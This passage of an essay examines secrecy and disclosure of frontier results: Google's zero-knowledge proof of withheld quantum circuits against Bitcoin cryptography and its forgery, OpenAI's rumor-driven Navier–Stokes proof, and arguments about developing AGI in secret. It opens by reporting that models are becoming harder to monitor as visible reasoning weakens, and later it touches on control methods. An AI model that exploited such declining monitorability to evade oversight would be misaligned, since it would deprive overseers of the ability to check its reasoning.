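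Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found a similar trend in models it tests before their release. Its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected.

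A developer could give testers like these the raw traces in confidence and still keep them from rivals. That would answer many of the safety objections to hiding the traces, though it would not help the lawyer or the programmer. Sharing them with testers would become less useful if models wrote down less of their reasoning. The traces would then also be less valuable to rivals, which would weaken the commercial reason for hiding them.

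## Google's unpublished quantum circuits

On March 31, 2026, Google announced that its researchers had found a method that would greatly reduce the computing resources a future quantum computer needs to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum. Google withheld the method but published a zero-knowledge proof, which let outsiders verify that Google had it without seeing how it worked. About two months later a researcher in France matched the result and put his version online.

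OpenAI had revealed o1's general method along with its results, and any customer could query the model. Google told rivals precisely what it had achieved and gave proof, but tried to hide the rest. The case is therefore close to an experiment on how much a rival gains from knowing that something is possible.

### One addition and the full attack

A Bitcoin owner spends coins with a private key, which is a secret number. The matching public key is a point on the elliptic curve secp256k1, which Ethereum also uses. Calculating the public key from the private one is easy, but an ordinary computer would need an impossibly long time to reverse the calculation. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer recover the private key.

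Nobody has such a computer. Today's machines have only hundreds to thousands of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, according to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026). These qubits make frequent errors, so a machine that runs Shor's algorithm would have to combine hundreds of physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. A quantum circuit is the full list of operations the machine performs. How hard the attack is to run depends mostly on how many logical qubits the circuit needs and how many Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive elementary operation, it contains.

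The attack consists mainly of adding points on the curve, and Google's proof covers a circuit for one such addition. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) claimed two versions of this circuit in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. One needs at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million gates, while the other needs 1,425 qubits but only 2.1 million gates.

A full attack takes 28 additions, each with three table lookups of 65,536 gates, and 16 more qubits. For the version with fewer qubits, the total is

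28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 65,536) ≈ 81 million gates

on 1,191 qubits. Google stated this as at most 90 million gates and 1,200 qubits, and the other version as at most 70 million gates and 1,450 qubits. The best earlier design needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits.

Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough, about a twentieth of the previous figure. The machine could do half the work in advance, then find the private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to steal a payment in progress.

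### What the proof establishes

Researchers normally check a circuit by reading it. Google instead wrote a public test program and ran it on the secret circuit with a tool that produces a short proof that the program finished successfully. The program does four things:

1. It computes a hash of the circuit, a short fingerprint that Google then published.
2. It uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs.
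3. It simulates the circuit on each input and stops if any answer is wrong.
4. It counts the qubits and gates and stops if they exceed the claimed limits.

An ordinary computer can run these simulations because Google used only operations that are easy to simulate one input at a time. Anyone who checks the proof learns that some circuit passed every step, but sees none of its gates.

The hash commits Google to one circuit. If Google ever publishes the circuit, anyone can confirm that it is the one from March. A reader commenting on Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* asked how anyone could know that the hash did not belong to something else. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement, replied that the proof ties the hash to the circuit that passed the tests.

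Google cannot pick easy test inputs because they are derived from the circuit, and using 9,024 of them prevents it from making trivial changes to a faulty circuit until one version passes. Each change produces new tests, and a circuit that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs would pass 459 tests about one time in a hundred, so with that many tests a cheat would succeed after about a hundred tries. With 9,024 tests, the chance of passing is 0.99^9,024, or less than 1 in 2^130, and no computer could make that many tries. The proof therefore shows that the circuit is right at least 99 percent of the time, which is good enough for Shor's algorithm.

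The proof does not cover the full attack, the number of physical qubits or the nine-minute figure. Google derived those from the resources needed for one addition, using assumptions explained in the paper. The paper also revealed some general features of the design, such as processing the key 16 bits at a time, but Google considered these standard and unlikely to help an attacker. Google noted the irony that the proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer powerful enough to run the secret circuit could forge the proof.

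### Why Google withheld the circuits

Google's quantum researchers had previously published such work in full, including their best circuits for attacking RSA, another widely used cryptosystem. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney recalls that he found the new improvement about a year before his June post and expected to publish it as usual, but met resistance. He thinks a quantum computer that can break this cryptography is possible within years, though not likely. If one arrives that soon, some companies won't have replaced their cryptography in time, and publishing an attack might help attackers more than defenders. The proof was a compromise, and Gidney was easy to persuade because he had always wanted to publish one.

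Babbush and colleagues argued that defenders need an accurate estimate of the computing resources an attack would require, since people who overestimate them may put off switching to cryptography that resists quantum computers. Google withheld its circuit because an attacker would need one and defenders can use the estimate without it. Embargoes on software flaws usually last a few months, but replacing the cryptography of a whole currency takes much longer. Some owners have lost their keys and can never move their coins to safety. Google estimated that up to 2.3 million dormant bitcoins are vulnerable.

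The proof was also supposed to prevent panic. A cryptocurrency has value only while people trust it, so an alarming estimate without evidence could do damage even if it were false. Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that such estimates "can themselves represent an attack on the system." They said Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to adopt the same method.

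Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, doubted at the time that the secrecy would help much, because other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew that one existed. He had been thinking of the physicists who kept their fission calculations secret in 1940. The cryptographers and security experts he most respected rejected the comparison and told him that they had learned from decades of experience to publish.

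### The forged proof

In April the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's test program to produce its own proof, which apparently beat Google's on every measure. The proof certified a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company had made no quantum breakthrough.

Google's program did not check that each operation in the hidden circuit had a valid code number. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits found invalid numbers that made the program perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also let one qubit serve as both the inputs and the output of an operation. This destroys information by resetting the qubit to zero, but a quantum circuit has to be reversible. Ryan could therefore pass off an ordinary program as a quantum circuit. It performed almost 6 million Toffoli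 gates, but Google's verification software accepted the claim that it performed none.

Google repaired the code, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims. But for about two weeks, nobody could tell from the proof alone whether the breakthrough was real. Anyone who believed Google's claim during that time was relying on the company's reputation, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and the people who write the proof software, rather than eliminating it. Ryan found the bugs only because Google had released the test program with good documentation.

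The forgery also showed that a rival could infer from the published qubit count roughly where to look for Google's new idea. A point on the curve takes up 512 qubits (two numbers of 256 bits), which leaves 663 of Google's 1,175 for everything else. The hardest step in adding points is a division, and known quantum versions of one standard method need about 512 extra qubits to keep that step reversible. Trail of Bits observed that Google would have had to solve this problem if it used that method.

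### Schrottenloher's open circuits

André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, posted his circuits at the start of June. That was 63 days after Google's paper, according to PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Schrottenloher's *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) describes the design in detail and links to the code. His circuits use slightly more qubits than Google's and about a tenth fewer gates.

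| | Google, fewer qubits | Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | Google, fewer gates | Schrottenloher, fewer gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One addition, qubits | 1,175 | 1,192 | 1,425 | 1,446 |
| One addition, gates | 2.7 million | 2.4 million | 2.1 million | 1.9 million |
| Full attack, qubits | 1,191 | 1,208 | 1,441 | 1,462 |
| Full attack, gates | 81 million | 72 million | 64 million | 58 million |

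The figures for the full attack come from the formula for 28 additions. The gate counts agree with those in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

Schrottenloher's circuit saves the most qubits in the division. The usual method, the extended Euclidean algorithm, repeatedly shrinks one pair of numbers while updating a second pair, so both pairs take up qubits at the same time. Schrottenloher's circuit first works only on the shrinking pair and records its decisions as a string of bits. It then uses this record to update the second pair. In the most compact version, the record takes about 543 qubits and the second pair takes 512, so the circuit needs about 1,055 qubits plus some working space.

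He credits this idea to an earlier paper by Tanuj Khattar and others, which used it for a different kind of calculation. Khattar is one of the researchers behind Google's secret circuits.

### Gidney's explanation

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and admitted that his team had not expected the secret to last the year. About four months before the announcement, Google researchers had published a paper on an unrelated quantum algorithm for optimization problems. That algorithm also depends on efficient multiplication, and the paper explained how to multiply in less space. Anyone who read the team's earlier papers could put "two and two together," Gidney wrote. Quantum circuits use the same few components, such as adders and multipliers, so a team that wants to hide one improvement has to hide others too.

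Gidney thought the secret would have come out even without that paper. Refusing to share a solution attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. His example was George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Gidney's last reason was that criminals or hostile governments could learn from a proof of possession whom to threaten. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

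The dates give some support to Gidney's second reason, because Google had the improvement long before it said anything.

| Period | What outsiders had | Public match |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to about November 2025 | Neither the technique nor the news | None |
| About November 2025 to March 2026 | The technique, published for another purpose | None |
| April and May 2026 | The technique and the news, with exact costs | Schrottenloher's, after two months |

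The technique was public for about four months before the announcement, and nobody published a match. Schrottenloher published one about two months after the announcement. This is better evidence for Wiener's claim than the Q* rumor, but it is only one case, and the periods are short. Four months may have been too little time for someone to notice the technique, apply it and write a paper. Schrottenloher had also already co-written a design for the same attack that used even fewer qubits but far more gates, so he might have found the improvement without Google's help.

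Besides learning that a better circuit existed, rivals learned from the news exactly how good it was and who had built it, so they knew whose earlier papers to read. An anonymous rumor that a more efficient attack existed would have been less useful to them.

### The case against publishing

Open publication has since considerably reduced the computing resources the attack needs. On May 30 the blockchain company Eigen Labs began a public contest to improve the circuit for one addition. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 people and their AI agents took part and built on each other's published work. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of gates, so lower was better. By July 26 the best circuit used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates, and its score was less than half that of Google's low-gate circuit.

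The contest's task was slightly easier than Google's because one of the two points was an ordinary known number. When Long and colleagues adapted the winning circuit for a full attack, it needed 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, for a score still about a third below Google's. They have not tested a complete attack. In the autumn, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reported an addition that needed only 893 qubits.

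By late November the published estimates for a full attack had fallen to about 1,450 qubits and 40 million gates, compared with Google's 64 million gates. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong et al., 2026) used a circuit from the contest to split the attack into 102 shorter runs of 1,246 qubits and 11.9 million gates each. This takes more computation overall, but the machine has to avoid errors only for the length of one run.

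A defender of secrecy could argue that all this helped attackers and did little for anyone else. Google's estimate was already enough reason to replace the cryptography, and a bank or a Bitcoin developer does not need the circuit to do so. Each reduction lets a smaller quantum computer carry out the attack, which may make it possible before the old cryptography is replaced. Long and colleagues cite one study that expects a full attack to become feasible between 2027 and 2033. Google aims to finish its migration by 2029, while draft US standards would allow the old cryptography until 2035.

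The experiment was also not a fair test of secrecy, since Google had already published the key technique. A team that planned ahead could hold back such a paper, though this would also withhold work that is useful for other problems. The team could also reveal less in the proof. Google's test program checks a circuit against whatever limits the prover chooses, so Google could have proved only that an addition takes fewer than 2,000 qubits. That would still have been a serious warning, and rivals would not have known how much further they could reduce the number of qubits.

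These are good arguments for delaying publication, but to prevent attacks the delay would have to last until most vulnerable systems had been replaced, or at least until somebody could build a quantum computer that could run the circuit. Google's secret lasted two months, during which no computer could have run the circuit, so it almost certainly prevented no attacks. If Google had said nothing at all, the secret might have lasted longer, but defenders would have had no warning. Trail of Bits adds that ordinary embargoes end with full disclosure because defenders benefit from the details, which a zero-knowledge proof does not give them.

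Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google's secrecy "backfired." That is a fair description of the attention it drew, because Gidney calls the contest a direct consequence of the paper. But publishing the circuits in March might have attracted just as many people, and they would have started from a better design. The proof succeeded as a warning, since Schrottenloher's circuits confirmed Google's estimate. Even the people involved did not agree on secrecy for long. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who co-wrote Google's paper, also helped write the paper on the contest.

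### When computing power is the obstacle

Schrottenloher needed expertise and a good idea, but no scarce equipment. Many AI capabilities also require a large data center. Suppose a developer keeps a capability secret for six months and a rival starts work on the day it finds out. If the rival needs two months to catch up, secrecy extends the developer's lead from two months to eight. If it needs two years to obtain chips and train a model, secrecy extends the lead from two years to two and a half.

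In the earlier entry calculation, only a doubtful rival waits for the news in this way. Against such rivals, secrecy protects an approach better when it is expensive to try. People will often try a clever idea without much hope of success if doing so costs little, but a company that thinks a data center will probably be wasted may not build one until someone else shows that the approach works.

Computing power can also replace some of the human ingenuity. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system in which language models propose circuits and a separate program checks and scores them. Working largely on its own, Claude reduced both the qubits and the gates in seven of eight circuits from several fields. The eighth circuit performs the same kind of division that dominates the attack on Bitcoin, and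 for it the search found a new design based on a method that had previously been impractical for quantum computers.

Schrottenloher's design was public by then, so this does not prove that Claude could have worked out Google's idea from the announcement. The contest provides some evidence that AI agents could not easily do so in the spring. No participant's agent applied the technique from Google's earlier paper until Schrottenloher published his version, after which the agents quickly used and improved it. But they had only a few days to find it before then, and the contest was still small. After the July cutoff, a participant working with an AI agent combined two older ideas into a substantially different way to do the division, which cut the number of gates to below a million.

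A search like this needs an exact goal and an automatic way to check each attempt. Google had to create both for its proof, and the contest adopted Google's method of generating 9,024 tests from the submitted circuit. A developer that proves a capability this way may therefore give its rivals' AI agents most of what they need to search for it. Announcing a capability that is hard to measure reveals much less.

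Good ideas can also make up for a lack of hardware. Google estimates that its circuits cut the number of physical qubits needed for the attack by a factor of about 20. An AI training method that saved as much computing power would be most valuable to a rival with few chips. A leading developer therefore has more reason to keep such a method secret than to hide what its largest model can do.

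## The Navier–Stokes rumor of September 2026

Like Google's quantum circuits, famous open problems in mathematics give AI agents an exact goal. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. It set an unreleased model to work on every problem still open on the list. Four days later, OpenAI had a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The rumor was at least partly false. The two mathematicians behind it had solved a related problem, and they had wanted a few more quiet weeks to write it up.

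### The problem and an unusual way to attack it

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. The prize question is whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. No real fluid can do that, so a blowup would mean the equations sometimes stop describing fluids correctly.

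The official problem statement has four versions, and proving any one of them solves the problem. In A and B the fluid always stays smooth, while in C and D it can blow up under a smooth outside force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts left the force out of the equations because they assumed it didn't affect whether a blowup could happen.

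Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, built their method around the force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combine infinitely many layers of flow, each well behaved by itself, into a flow that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough, which the prize rules don't allow. By 2023 they had a blowup of this kind for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The remaining step was to make the combined force smooth.

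### From August 15 to September 8

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been attempting that step for about a year. Buckmaster calls it a personal collaboration in which neither employer was officially involved. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | The pair prove a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations | Buckmaster |
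| August 22 | They verify the proof in Lean, a programming language that checks every step | Buckmaster |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears the rumor and starts its search | OpenAI |
| September 2 | Alpöge contacts an OpenAI employee | Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI |
| September 3 | Buckmaster e-mails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumor | Buckmaster |
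| September 5 | OpenAI's agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes checking it in Lean and contacts the pair about a joint announcement | OpenAI |
| September 7, shortly before midnight | The pair publish their results, and Buckmaster publishes his complaint | Scientific American |
| September 8 | OpenAI announces its proof | OpenAI |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. The company gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem, including all four versions of Navier–Stokes. It also assigned easier problems, including whether the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that they can. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler result. It used Codex to collect the most useful ideas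 from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, it switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

A group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof of versions C and D about 88 hours after the first ones started. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape as it speeds up. Several terms in the equations grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

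### What the rumor carried

OpenAI says it learned from the rumor only that solutions existed. Bubeck, who leads the company's work on mathematics, says he did not know that the pair had solved Euler but not Navier–Stokes until he spoke to Buckmaster on September 6. His first text message to Alpöge supports this. In it, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he offered the pair all the academic credit for "this historic result," which makes sense only if he thought they had solved Navier–Stokes too.

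Even this bare rumor gave OpenAI more information than Wiener's scientist has. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the rumor was that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem. A rival that believed this would learn that AI models could already solve such problems, and so that it made sense to try with its own agents. The rumor also narrowed the candidates from thousands of open problems to the six unsolved Millennium problems. In the terms used for other cases, it carried some direction, although it did not name the problem or the mathematical method.

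The rumor of a solution was false, but it led OpenAI to believe, correctly, that its model could find one. The pair believed they had a blowup for an easier variant of Navier–Stokes, but they had not finished verifying it and did not claim to have solved the prize problem. Nobody has identified two Millennium problems that anyone had solved by September 1.

The rumor's origin is unclear. Altman had spoken of rumors on the internet, but in *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026), Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, traced the earliest online version he could find to September 4, three days after OpenAI says it heard the story. Woit had also heard that Alpöge told colleagues at Anthropic that he and Buckmaster were close to a solution, and that the news reached OpenAI, possibly with some information about their methods. This is hearsay, but news passed on privately would explain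 the dates better than an internet rumor does.

### Whether OpenAI learned the method

Buckmaster's main evidence is the use of a force. Almost nobody else he knew of was using that approach, and he did not think a model could arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* quotes him calling the word "forced" a "bright red flag." He also points out that OpenAI sent its first prompt after hearing of the pair's progress. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the proof needed very little human input, but Buckmaster learned during their calls that a team had worked on the problem and tried several approaches.

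His other concern is Codex, which the pair had used for their drafts throughout the project. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. He does not accuse the company of using their data, and says he doesn't know whether it did.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live access to the web. Bubeck added that nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics.

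Bubeck's point about expertise is fairly weak, since someone with none could still pass on a tip to try a smooth force. The Euler result is better evidence for OpenAI, because the company's agents proved a blowup without a force, while the pair's proof used one. Bubeck said in a press briefing that the two Euler proofs used totally different means, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. If OpenAI had known the pair's method and set out to copy it, its agents would probably have started with the forced version.

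The Navier–Stokes proof, however, followed a method similar to the pair's. There are innocent explanations for this. Versions C and D explicitly allow a force, so a group of agents told to prove one of them would have had to consider using one. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work. Quanta Magazine reports that both efforts relied heavily on that work. Agents may easily find an approach that few people use if it is in the literature and they can try everything there.

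The timing also leaves open the possibility that Buckmaster's e-mail influenced OpenAI's decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. The e-mail, sent on Thursday, cannot have set off the search, which began 88 hours before it ended on Saturday, September 5. That puts its start between Tuesday morning and Wednesday morning. But if the Euler group was among the first to start, it finished on Thursday or Friday, and OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes at about the time it received the e-mail. Buckmaster did not name the problem he had solved, but he is known for his work on the equations of fluids, so his name alone was a hint. OpenAI says it shifted its agents because of the Euler result, which is a sufficient reason. Woit notes that OpenAI has not said when it realized whom the rumor was about.

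The public evidence fits OpenAI's account that it knew of a solution but not of a method, though nobody outside the company can confirm this. According to TNW, it would help to know which OpenAI products and plans the pair used and whether their data was eligible for training, and to see the agents' logs. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* explains that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out.

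### Would OpenAI have tried anyway?

OpenAI says it started the search because of the rumor and because its model had suddenly improved. Altman mentioned only the rumor and said the company was "curious if ours could do it too."

OpenAI had good reason to try such problems even without a rumor. Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that by early August an earlier internal model had solved ten significant open problems in mathematics and computer science. Woit thinks AI companies probably test their new models on the Millennium problems regularly, but with limited computing power. On October 6, OpenAI published hundreds more results from the internal model, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI would surely have posed the Navier–Stokes problem to the model at some point that autumn.

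But an ordinary attempt might have failed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems for the October release and published results on 372 of them. It estimates that each result took 1 million to 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion, at least 6,500 times as many. OpenAI would have needed some reason to use that many tokens on one problem.

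The Euler result gave it that reason. That result took only a small part of the search, since 100 agents worked on it for 50 hours, and 10,000 agents could do the same amount of work in half an hour. A routine test of the model could have included the Euler problem and led to the same decision. The rumor therefore probably led OpenAI to find the proof weeks or a few months earlier than it otherwise would have. But those weeks mattered to Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were also working on Navier–Stokes and needed only a little more time to present what they already had.

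### Testing a rumor for millions of dollars

Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's best model on sale. OpenAI gave the same figure for a customer attempting something similar. OpenAI's own cost was lower, at several million dollars by Bubeck's estimate.

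At Willison's price, the Navier–Stokes work accounts for $6.5 million and everything else for $8.5 million, so not knowing which problem to work on cost OpenAI at most $8.5 million. A human research group would have had to choose one problem, and perhaps one version of it, and work on it for years. In the earlier example of four equally likely approaches, a rival stayed out because it could afford to try only one. When trying all of them costs a few million dollars and takes less than a week, hiding the direction gives much less protection.

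Whether the rumor is true also matters less when testing it is cheap. Suppose a company thinks solving a Millennium problem would bring it $150 million worth of publicity and new customers. If it sees a one in ten chance of success, it can justify a $15 million search without finding out who started the rumor. It can spend less by starting with an easier problem and stopping if the agents make no progress.

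Because the test is so fast, a leak can now harm the person who found the result first. Scientists have always had to keep a result quiet for some time before publishing it, and a leak in the last few weeks used to be fairly harmless because nobody could catch up before the paper came out. OpenAI needed four days, less time than Buckmaster and Alpöge needed to make their proof readable. Willison compared this to the rumored software bugs that attackers' agents can now find, and wondered whether news of any unpublished solution might lead others to spend millions of dollars to get there first.

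This applies only to results that a computer can check. A rival that hears of a new drug or a better way to train models still has to run experiments. Few organizations can also run 10,000 agents on an unreleased model. For now, anyone keeping a mathematical result secret has to worry about only a handful of companies, although some of them also sell the tools mathematicians use.

### A rushed release

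Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks making the AI-written proofs readable to mathematicians. Instead they published three results within days of hearing that the rumor was spreading. Buckmaster apologized for the quality and called the Euler paper "AI slop." A mathematician who met them that week wrote in a comment on Woit's post that the two had not slept on the Sunday night before the release.

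They could not easily have stopped the rumor. In his e-mail to OpenAI, Buckmaster wrote that there was confusion about which problem had been solved, but he did not clear it up. Saying that they had solved Euler with a smooth force, not Navier–Stokes, would have corrected the false story but revealed the true direction of their work. Anyone who hides a result has the same difficulty correcting exaggerated reports of it.

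Publishing quickly did protect their credit for the Euler result. They posted their papers about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, along with Lean code that anyone could check. TNW pointed out that OpenAI, by contrast, had at first only described its proof to reporters. OpenAI recognized them as the first to solve the forced Euler problem and said it did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize.

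The two sides disagree about who was to get credit for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered him two arrangements. In one, the pair would publish the Euler result and OpenAI would publish Navier–Stokes the next day. In the other, he alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found the proof. He says Bubeck twice asked to have Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck replies that he never tried to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, and that he was discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, which he thought an Anthropic employee should not sign.

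Buckmaster refused both offers and said he would go public. Bubeck then asked why he would ruin his career, which Buckmaster took as a threat. Bubeck has apologized for the wording and says he withdrew the remark immediately. No recording or independent inquiry has settled what they said.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said that "even the rumor of someone working on a massive problem" can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it first. He feared that mathematicians would stop telling each other about promising ideas. Both AI efforts depended on that kind of sharing, because they used methods that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published years before anybody could solve the problem. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consults went further and asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

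Silence would not end the rumors. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, people online speculated that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the encryption on the internet. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic then announced an attack on one little-used encryption method, which would need a quantum computer with more qubits than there are atoms in the known universe. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it irresponsible to let the rumor continue. After September, other companies had reason to test such rumors.

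### Two proofs in one day

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic version of P versus NP that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI published its own proof 3 hours and 47 minutes later.

Both proofs concern the permanent, a number computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the better-known determinant is *ad* − *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent quickly, because the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of the table's size *n*.

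| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed, at least | 2 to a power that grows like (log *n*)^(4/3) | 2 to a power that grows like (log *n*)^(5/4) |
| Computer-checked code | 73,000 lines | 440,000 lines |

Anthropic's result is slightly stronger because it rules out more methods. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar. Both papers first compress the calculation and then use diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof uses diagonalization for only one of two cases. The Chinese reporter 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, also found that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

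Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the proofs independent, but neither Aaronson nor Quanta Magazine reports whether either company knew of the other's work. OpenAI almost certainly did not start from Anthropic's paper. In September, OpenAI had needed 17 hours just to turn a finished proof into Lean code, and if it had copied Anthropic's argument, it could have copied Anthropic's stronger bound too.

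An earlier rumor could still have reached either company, since four days had been enough for Navier–Stokes. The similar techniques don't settle whether one did, because two strong models trained on the same literature may well find the same approach. In July 2026, two teams posted proofs of the same result in quantum encryption 3 hours and 18 minutes apart. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that the teams worked separately. No rumor of a solution had prompted them. Researchers from both teams had heard the question at the same talk that month, and both used OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, according to Scientific American.

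Still, two companies that each finish at a random time in the same two months have only about a 1 in 180 chance of publishing within four hours of each other. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI already had a proof, or nearly had one, and released it when Anthropic's appeared. If so, the news affected only when OpenAI published. It would also mean that Anthropic could not have kept VP ≠ VNP to itself for long by staying silent, and would have risked letting OpenAI publish first.

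## The dispute over developing AGI in secret

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days, although it had not released the model behind it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects companies to say much less about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task. This definition is stricter than OpenAI's, which covers most economically valuable work.

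A company with AGI in Kokotajlo's sense would have a system as good as the world's best AI researcher, in as many copies as it could afford to run. It could use those copies to build its next system before selling the first to anyone.

### The case for secrecy

People who favor secrecy mostly want to protect the leader's head start, since a leader in a close race cannot pause for safety work without being overtaken. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design and test after the AI itself works. With enough competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards in that time. He makes the same point about a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, because only a developer far ahead of its rivals could use the slow version and keep its lead.

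An announcement can shorten the leader's lead by persuading doubtful rivals to enter the race and confident ones to spend more, as Stalin did after Hiroshima. For example, the news might make the nearest rival work 25 percent faster while the leader needs Bostrom's six months for safety work.

| Time the rival needs at its current pace | Lead if the leader says nothing | Lead after an announcement | Is there time for the safety work? |
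|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 months | 4 months | No |
| 7 months | 7 months | 5.6 months | Only with secrecy |
| 12 months | 12 months | 9.6 months | Yes |

Secrecy changes the outcome only if the rival is between 6 and 7.5 months behind. If news of the AGI doubled the rival's speed, the range would widen to between 6 and 12 months. In both cases, the leader has to keep the secret for the whole period and use the time for safety, although it will be tempted to build a more powerful model instead.

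A company that announces AGI before securing the model's weights may also invite theft. An intelligence agency cannot break into every AI company at once, and it could use the announcement to decide which one is worth the most effort.

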